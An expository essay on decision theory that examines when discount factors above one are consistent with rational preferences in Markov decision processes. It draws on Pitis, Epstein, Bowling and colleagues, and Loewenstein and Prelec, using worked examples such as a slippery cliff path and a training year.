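For a plan Ω, let u(Ω) be the list of its utilities, one for each starting state. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states, the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the lists u(Ω) span the space, meaning that every list of that length is a weighted sum of some of them. Then for every stationary policy π, the powers of its matrix L shrink to zero, so I − L has the inverse I + L + L² + …, where I is the identity matrix.

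To prove it, fix a stationary policy π with rewards r and matrix L, and take any other plan Ω. Let uₙ be the utilities of following π for n steps and then switching to Ω, so that u₀ = u(Ω). By the representation theorem,

uₙ = r + L uₙ₋₁

u(π) = r + L u(π)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the rewards, and repeating the step n times gives

uₙ − u(π) = Lⁿ [u(Ω) − u(π)]

By horizon continuity, the left side goes to zero as n grows. So Lⁿ shrinks every difference u(Ω) − u(π), and every weighted sum of such differences, to zero. If the differences span the space, Lⁿ shrinks every list to zero. Applying Lⁿ to a list with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else gives a column of Lⁿ, so every column goes to zero. The inverse of I − L follows because (I − L)(I + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = I − Lⁿ, which approaches I.

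In the 2026 paper, Pitis restates the conclusion as a spectral radius below one for every stationary policy, including policies that choose actions at random. When a policy chooses at random, each entry of L is an average over the actions.

When the theorem applies, a false solution like −1130 can't occur. A designer who writes down rewards and discounts directly has no such guarantee and has to check the spectral radius.

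Pitis calls the theorem the "generalized successor representation", after the inverse matrix. Each entry of the inverse is the expected number of visits to a state, with each visit weighted by the discounts that came before it. For the plan worth 182.5, the row for the high path is 2.5, 1.5 and 13.5. Multiplying these weighted visits by the rewards in the three states gives the value again:

(2.5 × 25) + (1.5 × −10) + (13.5 × 10) = 62.5 − 15 + 135 = 182.5

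With a fixed discount, the matrix is the successor representation that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Pitis suggests it may be easier to ask people for these long-run totals than for single discounts, because a tiny change in a discount can change values a lot. Raising a fixed discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by over 10%.

### What the spanning assumption does

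Horizon continuity compares plans, so it can restrict L only where plans differ in utility. The spanning assumption ensures that they differ in enough ways.

However, the assumption as Pitis states it is slightly too weak. The proof needs the differences u(Ω) − u(π) to span the space, and Pitis wrongly infers this from the fact that the lists u(Ω) span it. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, but their difference, (1, −1), spans only a line.

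The slippery cliff is itself a counterexample. Here are the utilities of three policies from the high, middle and low paths:

| Policy | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go down from either path | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Hold on, go down after a slip | 182.5 | 80 | 100 |
| Hold on, stay on the middle path after a slip | 62.5 | 0 | 100 |

These three lists span the three-dimensional space, so Pitis's assumption holds. But the low path is worth 100 under every plan, so every difference between two lists has a zero in the last place, and we can choose Γ(LL) as freely as on the original cliff. We can replace Pitis's reward of 10 and discount of 0.9 with a reward of −50 and a discount of 1.5, because −50 + 1.5 × 100 = 100. The preferences still satisfy all seven axioms. But the powers of L now grow like 1.5ⁿ, and the discounted rewards on the low path add up to minus infinity, so the value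 of 100 is now a false solution, this time a positive one.

The assumption can also fail when we add a constant to every utility, even though this leaves the preferences unchanged and so should not affect whether the theorem applies. For example, subtracting 100 from every utility puts a zero in the last place of every list, and the lists then no longer span the space. Adding a constant does not change the differences, and the proof is correct as it stands if we require them to span instead. Pitis keeps the original assumption in the 2026 restatement.

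The stronger requirement fails for any state with only one possible future, such as the end state of a game. Pitis remarks that one can add hypothetical states or actions to make the original assumption true, and the same fix works here. Suppose the agent could also crawl along the low path, and crawling one step before walking on were worth 95. Walking n steps and then crawling once would be worth 100 − 5 × Γ(LL)ⁿ. This approaches 100 only if Γ(LL) is below one, so horizon continuity would now limit the discount. Without such an extra action, the modeller can still choose a discount below one for the low path, as Pitis did.

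The high path needs no extra action. The first two policies in the table differ only on the high path, by 112.5 in value. Following the second policy for n steps and then switching to the first changes the value by 112.5 × (0.5 × Γ(HH))ⁿ, compared with following the second throughout. Horizon continuity requires this difference to approach zero as n grows, so Γ(HH) must be below 2 whatever discount the modeller picks for the low path.

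## The endlessly repeated action: an argument that no discount can exceed one

An older argument rules out every discount above one, including the 1.2 on the slippery path. Pitis attributes it to Epstein and to Richard Meyer, whose 1976 chapter "Preferences over Time" derived the same kind of recursion, with a reward and a multiplier (the discount) for each step. Both reached their conclusion by considering what would happen if the agent took the same step again and again.

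### Repeating one step

The argument makes three assumptions:

- Every trajectory has a utility of its own, which comes directly from the agent's preferences.
- All these utilities lie between two fixed limits.
- The agent can rank arbitrary trajectories, including those that repeat one step any number of times.

Pitis supposes that some step has a discount above one. The trajectory that repeats this step forever must have a utility, so the step's reward must be zero, because otherwise the discounted rewards would add up to infinity. Putting the step in front of any trajectory with nonzero utility therefore just multiplies that utility by the discount. Doing this repeatedly makes the utilities grow past any limit, which contradicts the second assumption.

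The claim that the reward must be zero is doubtful. If trajectories have utilities of their own, the utility of the endless repetition need not be the sum of its rewards. It only has to satisfy the recursion U = R + ΓU, and for Γ above one this has a finite solution:

U* = −R/(Γ − 1)

A reconstruction of the argument can do without that claim and allow any reward. Let Uₙ be the utility of n repetitions followed by some fixed trajectory. Then Uₙ₊₁ = R + ΓUₙ, while U* = R + ΓU*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

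Uₙ₊₁ − U* = Γ × (Uₙ − U*)

So each repetition multiplies the distance from U* by Γ. With the reward of 25 and discount of 1.2 from the slippery path, U* is −25/0.2 = −125, and the utilities develop like this:

| Utility of what follows | After 1 repetition | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 121 | 1,144 | about 1.87 million |
| 0 | 25 | 649 | about 1.14 million |
| −125 | −125 | −125 | −125 |
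| −200 | −215 | −589 | about −683,000 |

Only a continuation worth exactly −125 keeps the same utility as the action is repeated. The utilities can therefore stay bounded only if every possible continuation is worth −125, which means the agent doesn't care what happens after the step. Its preferences then don't determine the discount, and we could just as well choose a discount below one.

Bleichrodt and colleagues work through a case that keeps a utility for every trajectory and gives up only the limits. They take consumption streams that eventually become constant, use a discount factor above one, and value the constant part by the formula for U*. The resulting preferences are complete, consistent, and satisfy Koopmans's main conditions, but they rank constant streams backwards. With a discount factor of 1.2, a reward of 25 forever is worth −125 and a reward of 30 forever is worth −150,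 although switching from 25 to 30 for any finite number of periods is an improvement. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to someone who prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. These preferences also violate the paper's condition that the sufficiently remote future has little effect on preference.

### Where Epstein's bound comes from

Epstein's consumer has a level of consumption between zero and some maximum in each period. The objects of preference are lotteries over infinite consumption streams, and every stream within those levels is included. Epstein makes four assumptions:

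- The consumer strictly prefers some stream to some other stream.
- There is a level of consumption that can be inserted as a new first period, with everything else postponed by one period, without changing how the consumer ranks any two lotteries.
- The level of consumption today does not affect how the consumer ranks lotteries over later consumption.
- The consumer maximizes the average of a utility function that is continuous over streams.

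The last assumption also implies boundedness, which isn't on this list. Epstein counts two streams as close if their early periods are close, however much they differ later. Because consumption has a maximum, the set of all streams is then compact, and a continuous function on a compact set is bounded.

The second and third assumptions lead to the recursion U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y), where c is consumption today, y is the stream that follows and B(c) is a positive discount. Epstein takes two streams, one better than the other, and puts n periods of consumption c in front of both. The difference in utility between them is now B(c)ⁿ times the original difference. If B(c) were above one, this difference would exceed any bound as n grows. Because the argument compares two streams, it doesn't need the fixed point U*.

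Epstein also excludes a discount of exactly one. If B(c) = 1, the recursion for the stream that repeats c forever is U = v(c) + U, so v(c) = 0. Adding any number of periods of c to the start of a stream then leaves its utility unchanged. As the number of added periods grows, the resulting stream approaches the one that repeats c forever, so by continuity every stream must have the same utility as that one. This contradicts the first assumption, so the discount is strictly below one.

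In an appendix, Epstein repeats the derivation with a different notion of closeness between streams, under which the distant future may matter as much as the present. The set of streams is then no longer compact, so Epstein has to assume separately that utility is bounded.

The continuity in the main theorem closely resembles Pitis's horizon continuity. "Consume c for n periods, then switch" must approach "consume c forever" as n grows, just as following a plan for n steps and then switching must approach following it forever. On the original cliff, horizon continuity likewise requires a discount below one for staying on the high path. Pitis's axioms therefore imply Epstein's conclusion for any action certain to return the agent to the same state, as long as the agent cares what comes next. The two results differ only for actions that the agent can't be sure of repeating.

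Koopmans studied streams without chance events and established impatience for only some of them. Epstein established it for all streams and credited the stronger result to lotteries, which fitted the common view that uncertainty adds to the case for discounting. On the slippery path, however, uncertainty makes a discount factor above one possible, because the slippery footing removes the option of staying on the high path for certain. Epstein's consumer can gamble on streams but can also have any stream for certain, including each constant one.

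### Pitis's two replies

Pitis gives two reasons for rejecting the argument.

First, the agent in this framework ranks prospects, not trajectories. We can value a trajectory only by unrolling the recursion and adding up its discounted rewards, and this sum may not converge.

The second reply is that even if every plausible trajectory has a bounded utility, an endless repetition of one step may not be a plausible trajectory. A chess player can open by moving the king's pawn two squares (e4) but can't keep repeating the move, because the pawn is no longer on its starting square. Pitis argues that it makes no sense to ask for a preference about such a sequence, even hypothetically.

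The second reply is enough to defend some discounts above one. An agent that alternates between states A and B, with a discount of 1.25 on leaving A and 0.5 on leaving B, can't leave A twice in a row. The cliff walker can jump from the high path to the middle path only once. In general, suppose there are finitely many states and the discounts around every possible loop multiply to less than one, even if single discounts exceed one. A long trajectory consists of many loops and a short remainder, so its discounts multiply to nearly zero, and the returns of all possible trajectories lie between fixed limits.

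The slippery path fails this test, because one successful attempt is a loop from the high path to itself with a discount of 1.2. Unlike the sequence of chess moves, any finite run of successes has a positive probability. If the agent goes down after its first slip, a slip on the tenth attempt gives a return of 1,144.3, and the return grows without limit as the first slip comes later. An agent that wanted the utilities of all possible trajectories to lie within fixed limits would have to reject these preferences, even if it excluded the trajectory that never slips, which has probability zero.

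So the slippery path needs the first reply. On that view, 1,144.3 is a term in an average, with a weight of 1/1,024, and not the utility of anything the agent can choose. The utilities of prospects are still bounded. The worst prospect, jumping from the high path to the middle path and staying there, is worth −2, and the best, holding on and going down after a slip, is worth 182.5. Pitis's agent therefore satisfies a boundedness condition much like Epstein's, but for prospects instead of trajectories.

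A critic could object that if someone repaired the path so that staying on it was certain, a discount of 1.2 would make the value of staying forever infinite. Pitis's framework avoids this because the discount belongs to an action with particular chances of success. Trying to stay on the repaired path is a different action, and horizon continuity requires its discount to be below one. This is consistent, but it means that repairing the path must change how much weight the agent gives to everything after a successful step. The only basis for this change in the axioms is the need for a finite total.

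### Preferences over finite histories

A theory can also accept trajectories as objects of preference and still allow discounts above one if it ranks only histories that end. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* takes this approach. Its outcomes are all finite histories that can occur in a given environment, including the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. The agent's preferences over lotteries on these histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

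The paper adds only one axiom, memorylessness, under which the agent's ranking of what could happen from a state does not depend on how that state was reached. Let τ be any history that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over histories that start from s. Write τ·L for the lottery in which τ happens first and L follows. The agent prefers τ·L to τ·M exactly when it prefers L to M.

The theorem says that the agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

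u(empty history) = 0

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

and the agent maximizes the average of u. A transition here includes the next state as well as the state and action, so the multiplier may depend on where the agent ends up. The proof takes the same step as Pitis's. For a fixed transition t, the utilities of L and t·L rank all lotteries L in the same way, so u(t·L) is a constant r(t) plus a positive constant m(t) times u(L). In the other direction, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number never changes a ranking, so any rewards and positive multipliers give memoryless preferences. The multiplier is unique unless everything that can follow the transition is exactly as good as the empty history.

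The theorem sets no upper limit on m(t). If a transition has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2, one repetition is worth 25, two are worth 55, three are worth 91, and n are worth 125 × (1.2ⁿ − 1). These values grow without bound, but each is finite, which is all the axioms require. So an agent can have preferences over histories without contradiction, provided that utilities may be unbounded.

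The paper calls a process with such rewards and multipliers an affine-reward Markov decision process. Its rankings of histories can look odd at first. For example, suppose a trip has two legs. The first leg can be scenic, with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, or dull, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5. The second leg has a good option worth 10 and a mediocre one worth 8. Taken alone, the scenic leg beats the dull leg and the good option beats the mediocre one. But the scenic leg followed by the good option is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while the dull leg followed by the mediocre option is worth 1 + 1.5 × 8 = 13. Memorylessness allows this because it only constrains comparisons between futures that follow the same past. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to one and rules such rankings out.

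The paper considers infinite trajectories only when it compares policies. It defines the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit, as n grows, of the utility of its first n transitions, and notes that this limit may not exist. If the average of these utilities exists for every policy and every starting state, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. On the slippery path the average exists, because the chance of staying times the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which is below one. On a repaired path with the same multiplier, the product would be 1.2 and the average would be infinite.

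### The upper limit in the fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues also rank lotteries over finite histories, but they do have an upper limit. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that for every transition t and all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Here γ(t) is the discount for the transition, and the axiom requires it to be between zero and one. In terms of utilities, the indifference means

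u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

so putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). If B is the empty history, this becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of the transition alone. That is the same recursion as before.

This derivation does not use the upper limit. For example, if the discount is 1.2, the transition's reward is 25, A is worth 80 and B is worth 0, then t·A is worth 25 + 1.2 × 80 = 121 and t·B is worth 25. The probability in the axiom is 1/2.2, or 5/11. The first gamble has an average utility of 5/11 × 121 = 55, and the second has 5/11 × 25 + 6/11 × 80 = 55. The agent is indifferent, as the axiom requires, and both gambles are ordinary lotteries.

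Bowling and colleagues show in Theorem 6.1 that if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, the fifth axiom together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is equivalent to memorylessness. The upper limit of one on γ(t) is therefore an extra assumption about preferences, which neither expected utility nor memorylessness implies.

The theorem needs a small correction at zero. If γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between t·A and t·B for all A and B, but memorylessness requires it to prefer t·A to t·B whenever it prefers A to B. The published proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence holds in that case. To include zero, memorylessness must also allow transitions that make everything after them irrelevant, as the end of a game does.

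Bowling and colleagues limit discounts to at most one, and their purposes require nothing higher. They want to settle whether maximizing a sum of rewards can express every goal, and they want their sum to cover the usual forms of that objective. A constant discount below one gives the standard discounted return, a discount of one throughout gives total or average reward, and an occasional zero separates one episode from the next. They adopt variable discounts from a 2017 paper by Martha White, which has the same upper limit.

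The limit also has a practical benefit that they don't mention. They define preferences over histories first, and the environment then determines only which histories can happen. A discount of 1.2 on a transition would therefore apply in every environment, including one where the agent can repeat that transition with certainty. Suppose waiting has no reward and a discount of 1.2, and the agent can collect a prize of 70 whenever it likes. Collecting at once is worth 70, waiting one step first is worth 84, and waiting two steps is worth 100.8. Each extra step of waiting makes the plan better, but waiting forever is the worst plan because it never earns any reward. With a discount of at most one, waiting without reward can never increase the value of a prize. Pitis's horizon continuity also excludes this case, but it applies to the whole plan in its environment, so it can still allow a discount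 of 1.2 where repetition is uncertain.

### When one goal has absolute priority

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* keeps the multiplier and puts no upper limit on it. Without the continuity axiom, utilities in this theory are lists of numbers and multipliers are matrices. The agent compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. Each diagonal entry of a matrix multiplies the utility at one level of priority. It must be positive to preserve the order of preference, but it can be arbitrarily large. The exception is an event that ends everything, for which the whole matrix is zero. The paper rewords memorylessness to allow such events, exactly as Theorem 6.1 requires.

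One application is an agent that puts safety above everything else. Its first number is minus the probability of a disaster, and its second is the expected reward, with the reward counted as zero if a disaster happens. For an event that doesn't end the process, the first diagonal entry must be one, because such an event doesn't make a later disaster any less bad. The second entry multiplies rewards and can be any positive number.

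The paper introduces a limit only later, when it proves that some policy depending only on the current state is optimal from every starting point. The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry is below one, by analogy with the usual condition on γ. This is a condition for planning over an infinite future and does not come from the preference axioms. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the paper's own safety application, where the first entry is one.

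### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

These theorems allow unbounded utilities because each lottery has finite support (only finitely many outcomes have positive probability), so its expected utility is finite. The continuity axiom also holds, because however good an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth less than any given improvement.

This changes if the agent has to rank every lottery with infinitely many outcomes. In the earlier example, with a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2, n repetitions of the transition are worth 125 × (1.2ⁿ − 1). Suppose a lottery guarantees one repetition and gives a 90% chance of another after each one. Each further repetition multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the value by more than 1.2. Since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, each term in the average is more than 1.08 times the one before, so the average is infinite. Any chance of playing this lottery,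 however small, would then be better than any history, which violates continuity.

The sure-thing principle, from Leonard Savage's 1954 work on choice under uncertainty, prevents the agent from avoiding this by giving the lottery a finite utility that isn't its average. Under this principle, a lottery is at least as good as some alternative if every one of its outcomes is. Suppose a shortened version of the lottery stops after at most N repetitions. In the original, every outcome beyond N is at least as good as N repetitions, so the original is at least as good as the shortened version. But the average of the shortened version grows without limit as N increases, so no finite utility for the original is high enough. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* proposes the same principle as a way to include infinite trajectories among the outcomes. If one adopts it and applies the axioms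 to all infinite lotteries, utilities must be bounded. The argument from repetition then rules out a multiplier above one for any transition that the agent can repeat indefinitely, if it cares about what follows that transition.

The alternative is to allow only some infinite lotteries. If the chance of another repetition is 50% instead of 90%, the relevant product is 0.6 and the average is 62.5. The returns then have the same distribution as on the slippery path when the agent holds on and then stays on the middle path after a slip. Pitis also restricts lotteries to finitely many outcomes, but those outcomes are prospects, and a single prospect that runs forever can spread its probability over infinitely many trajectories. Such distributions are therefore unavoidable in Pitis's framework. Horizon continuity excludes plans whose utilities do not converge as the horizon grows.

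The same choice arises in Koopmans's theory, and Bleichrodt and colleagues settled it by restricting the streams that the consumer compares. They recount that Savage had the same problem because he required preferences over every possible act. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that this requirement forces utility to be bounded.

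## A year of training: what a discount above one says about delay and goals

The slippery path proves that a discount above one is possible, but a cliff walk gives little idea of why anyone would have such a preference. Consider instead a person who can spend a year in training before starting a career. The year, t, has a reward of −5, because it is dull and unpaid, and a discount of 1.25. A good career G has a utility of 100 and a poor career P a utility of 20. As before, the utility of a history is the reward of its first step plus the discount times the utility of the rest:

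u(t·G) = −5 + 1.25 × 100 = 120

u(t·P) = −5 + 1.25 × 20 = 20

The good career is better than the poor one by 80 without training and by 100 after it. The reward lowers both totals by 5, so it doesn't change the gap, and the discount is the ratio of the two gaps, 100/80. This preference could be sensible if more depends on the career after training. For example, whether a doctor does the job well matters to more patients than whether a clinic helper does.

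### Which career to delay

Nobody can observe a gap between utilities directly, so Bowling and colleagues express it through choices. An agent prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D exactly when it is indifferent between an even gamble on A or D and an even gamble on B or C. Gambles with uneven odds express other ratios between the two gaps. In their temporal γ-indifference axiom, Bowling and colleagues use such gambles to compare the gap between two futures with the gap between the same futures after a transition.

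For the training year, suppose a fair coin decides what happens, and the person can choose between two gambles:

- Heads is training followed by the good career, and tails is the poor career at once.
- Heads is training followed by the poor career, and tails is the good career at once.

Both gambles give an even chance of each career and an even chance of a year in training. They differ only in which career the training delays. The first has an average utility of (120 + 20)/2 = 70 and the second (20 + 100)/2 = 60, so the person would rather delay the good career.

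In general, if A is the better future, delaying A instead of B changes the average by

½ × (Γ − 1) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The reward of the step cancels because it appears in both averages. An agent therefore has a discount above one on a step exactly when it wants the step to come before the better of two futures in an even gamble. With a discount of 0.8, the average would be 47.5 if the person delayed the better career and 55.5 if they delayed the poor one, so they would delay the poor one. With a discount of one, as Bowling and colleagues note, the agent doesn't care which future it delays, even if one is far better than the other.

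If the agent is indifferent between the two gambles when the probability of heads is p, the discount is (1 − p)/p. In the example, both gambles are worth 64.4 at p = 4/9, so the discount is 5/4. Bowling and colleagues limit discounts to at most one, which amounts to requiring that p be at least one half.

### Measuring the discount

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for recovering rewards and discounts from preferences. It needs only short histories: each transition once, t, and each transition twice in a row, t·t. The algorithm sorts these histories by preference and finds their utilities from gambles between the best and the worst. Since u(t) is the reward of the transition, the recursion gives u(t·t) = u(t) + Γu(t), and so

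Γ = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If doing something once is worth 10 and doing it twice is worth 22, the second time is worth 12, so the discount is 1.2. If one year of training is worth −5 and two years are worth −11.25, the second year is worth −6.25, so the discount is 1.25. The second year is worse than the first because a discount above one amplifies later losses as well as later gains.

This method needs little information, but it is sensitive to error. If each of the values 10 and 22 could be off by 1, the discount could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.56, so we couldn't tell whether it is above one. Comparing the two careers gives a more reliable estimate because their utilities are far apart. With errors of up to 1 in each of the four utilities, the ratio of the gaps is still between 1.20 and 1.31. The repetition method also fails if the reward is zero, because it then divides zero by zero, and it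 makes little sense for a step that nobody can take twice.

The size of a discount also depends on the length of the step, as Pitis points out. If we split the training year into twelve equal months, each month has a discount of about 1.019.

### Wanting to wait

It is tempting to read a discount above one as a taste for waiting, but these are different preferences. An agent prefers to take a step before a given future, rather than have that future at once, if

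r(t) + (Γ − 1) × u > 0

where u is the utility of the future. For the training year this is −5 + 0.25u, which is positive only if u is above 20. The person wants to train before the good career, is indifferent about training before the poor one, and would rather skip training if the career were worth less than 20. With other rewards and discounts, any combination is possible:

| Reward of the step | Discount | Good career at once | Step first, then good career |
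|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.25 | 100 | 120 |
| −40 | 1.25 | 100 | 85 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 100 | 105 |
| −5 | 0.9 | 100 | 85 |

The discount is above one in the second row, but the year is too unpleasant to be worth it. In the third row the year is enjoyable enough to come first even though the discount is below one.

The reward alone doesn't show whether the year itself is good or bad either, because the reward depends on where we put the zero of utility. If we subtract 20 from every utility in the example, the careers are worth 80 and 0 at once, and 100 and 0 after training. The discount is still 1.25, but the reward of the year is 0 instead of −5. The sum r(t) + (Γ − 1)u is the same as before, so the person's choices about waiting don't change. Theories that rank histories fix the zero at the empty history. Pitis's theory doesn't fix the zero, so in that theory we can't say whether the year itself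 is good or bad.

### Savouring and improving sequences

People sometimes choose to wait for good things. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now for a kiss from a film star of their choice, at once or after a delay. On average, they would pay 1.78 times as much for a kiss in three days as for an immediate one, but only 0.64 times as much for a kiss in ten years. The study was small and hypothetical, and the standard error on the 1.78 was 0.49. The same students discounted sums of money in the usual way.

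Loewenstein's explanation is savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something. In the model, a delayed kiss is worth the discounted pleasure of the kiss plus the discounted pleasure of anticipating it, and the discount rate is positive throughout. Loewenstein therefore distinguishes "discounting", a preference for earlier over later utility, from "devaluing", a fall in an outcome's present value as the delay grows. Even with positive discounting, the present value of the kiss can rise as the delay grows over the first few days, which is negative devaluing.

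In the recursion, savouring would have to be part of the reward for a day of waiting, but that reward can't depend on what comes next, and savouring does. The exception is when the pleasure of anticipation is always the same fraction of the utility of everything that follows, because it then becomes part of the discount. With an ordinary discount of 0.95 per day and savouring worth 0.2 of what follows, the discount is 1.15. Three days of waiting then multiply the value by 1.52 and ten days by 4.05, and the value keeps growing as the wait gets longer, whereas the students' valuations rose and then fell.

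Loewenstein's model fits the rise and fall because people savour a distant event less, but it also implies that their preferences can be inconsistent over time. Someone who thinks that three days is the ideal wait may think so again three days later. Loewenstein calls this "reverse time inconsistency" and gives the example of children who hoard Halloween candy until it is stale. This inconsistency violates dynamic consistency, so no single set of rewards and discounts can represent both the plan and the later change of mind.

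Choices between sequences of events provide further evidence. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Of those who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when asked about having both dinners, a month apart, 57% of them put the French one last.

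Variable discounts could explain this, even if none is above one. Suppose a French dinner has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.8, a Greek dinner has 6 and 1, and a dinner at home has 0 and 0.9. If the choice is when to have a French dinner and when to eat at home, having the French dinner first is better, by 10 to 9. If the two dinners are French and Greek, having the Greek dinner first is better, by 16 to 14.8.

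However, Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home on most nights, so the two questions offered practically the same sequences, and no rewards or discounts can explain why the answers differed. They differed because the wording had made the students think of the dinners as a sequence.

A weekly discount above one doesn't fit either. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first. When they were 26 weeks apart, only 52% did. If every week had a discount above one, the longer gap would strengthen the preference for putting the aunt first. In an earlier paper, *Negative Time Preference* (1991), Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people want improvement only among events they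 see as parts of one sequence. The preference for improvement also depends on the kind of outcome. In a small classroom survey in *Better is worse, worse is better*, a large majority preferred 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks to the same sums in the opposite order.

One of Loewenstein's 1987 results conflicts with variable discounts of any size. Of 37 students, 84% preferred to have a French dinner on the second of three weekends instead of the first, eating at home on the others. When both options included a lobster dinner on the third weekend, 57% wanted the French dinner first. Let a French dinner have reward f and discount φ, let a weekend at home have reward h and discount η, and let x be the utility of the third weekend. Then

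French first: f + φh + φηx

Home first: h + ηf + ηφx

Both sequences contain the same two steps, so they multiply the future by the same total discount. The last terms are therefore equal, and the lobster can't change which sequence is preferred. Rewards and discounts can represent the students' preferences only if the state records earlier treats, so that lobster is worth less soon after a French dinner. The state would have to record more than the previous weekend, because Loewenstein and Prelec report a similar shift when they added weekends at home between the original three.

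### When only the goal matters

A person may also put up with a year of training because it leads to a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the example of running the Boston marathon. Someone with this goal will draw up a training plan, eat well and turn up for practice. If the runner cares only about the result, the discount on this preparation is exactly one, not above one, even though its purpose lies in the future.

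This follows from a theorem in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* about preferences that depend only on where a history starts and ends. The paper calls them path-oblivious and gives chess and tennis as examples. In gymnastics and diving, by contrast, it matters how the athlete performs. If an agent's preferences are path-oblivious, and every state can be reached from some common starting state, then each state has a number φ, called its potential, and the utility of any history is

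φ(end) − φ(start)

Suppose the potentials are 0 for an applicant, 30 for a graduate, 100 for someone with a good career and 20 for someone with a poor one. The training year is worth 30. For a graduate, the good career adds 70 and the poor one adds −10, a gap of 80. For an applicant who trains first, the totals are 100 and 20, so the gap is still 80. The starting potential cancels whenever we compare two endings, so no earlier step can change the gap. Every discount must therefore be one, except on steps after which nothing matters to the agent, where any discount works.

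The training can still be very valuable to such a person because it can improve the odds. If it raises the chance of the good career from 50% to 75%, the average utility of the career rises from 60 to 80. But this changes only the transition probabilities, not the utility of either career.

A discount above one requires an action that magnifies later rewards. Pitis calls such actions amplifying and mentions investments and compounding effects as examples. Suppose an investment increases a firm's capital by 25%, and all its later profits are proportional to its capital. If the state doesn't record the firm's capital, the investment has a discount of 1.25. If it does, we can include the increase in the later rewards instead and use a discount of one.

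Training can also raise the stakes by making failure worse. If the training year had a reward of −25 instead of −5, the good career would be worth 100 after training, the same as without it, and the poor one would be worth 0 instead of 20. This might describe someone who would find a poor career more bitter after giving up a year for it. The discount is still 1.25, and in the coin flip the person still prefers to delay the good career, for an expected value of 60 rather than 50.

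### Survival and copies

People often explain a discount of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the process continues after each step. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, if a step already ends the process with probability q, a discount of γ has the same effect as raising that probability to 1 − γ(1 − q). For a training year with no risk of ending and a discount of 1.25, the formula gives −0.25, which can't be a probability because the chance of continuing would have to be 1.25.

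Such a discount can instead be an expected number of successors. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, multiply each transition probability by the discount and call the result a transition rate. The rates for an action sum to its discount. If the sum is less than one, the remainder is the probability that the process ends. Rates that sum to more than one can describe a branching process, in which one individual may have several successors. Feinberg and Huang list population genetics and marketing among the applications.

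In this reading, the training year always produces one graduate and, a quarter of the time, a second. If we add up the utilities of all graduates, the expected total is −5 + 1.25u, as before. Only the average number of graduates matters, so five graduates with a probability of one quarter, and otherwise none, would give the same result.

On the slippery path, each attempt to stay leaves an average of 0.6 walkers on the high path and 0.6 on the middle path. If each walker goes down to the low path after a slip, the expected population grows for two steps and then shrinks. All the walkers together take 17.5 steps on average, which is the sum of the long-run visits calculated earlier (2.5, 1.5 and 13.5). The plan's value is finite because the population dies out.

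The copies help with calculation, but the axioms don't imply that they exist. The person in the example has one career, and its stakes are 25% higher after training.

### What choices within one process can reveal

Can we tell that the training year has a discount above one if we observe only the choices people make at their own stage? Applicants choose among plans for applicants, and graduates among plans for graduates, but nobody chooses between being an applicant and being a graduate.

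Give each state s a positive number w(s) and divide the utility of every prospect that starts in s by w(s). This changes no choice, because each choice compares prospects that start in the same state. Writing U′ for the new utilities, the Bellman equation becomes

U′(s, aΠ) = R(s,a)/w(s) + E[ Γ(s,a) × (w(s′)/w(s)) × U′(s′, Π) ]

The reward is divided by w(s), and the discount on a transition from s to s′ is multiplied by w(s′)/w(s). The new discount may depend on the next state as well as the action.

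Let w be 1 for an applicant and 0.5 for a graduate. The two careers are then worth 200 and 40 to a graduate, and the discount on the training year falls to 0.625. An applicant's utilities are still −5 + 0.625 × 200 = 120 and −5 + 0.625 × 40 = 20. All choices stay the same, but the discount is below one, so the answer is no. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* proves that, if utilities are simple sums of rewards, preferences from one starting state determine the preferences from every state reachable from it. The example shows that this fails once steps have multipliers.

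Rescaling can't always remove discounts above one, however. Around a cycle of states, each w appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so rescaling doesn't change the product of the discounts. It can therefore bring all discounts below one only if the product around every cycle is already below one.

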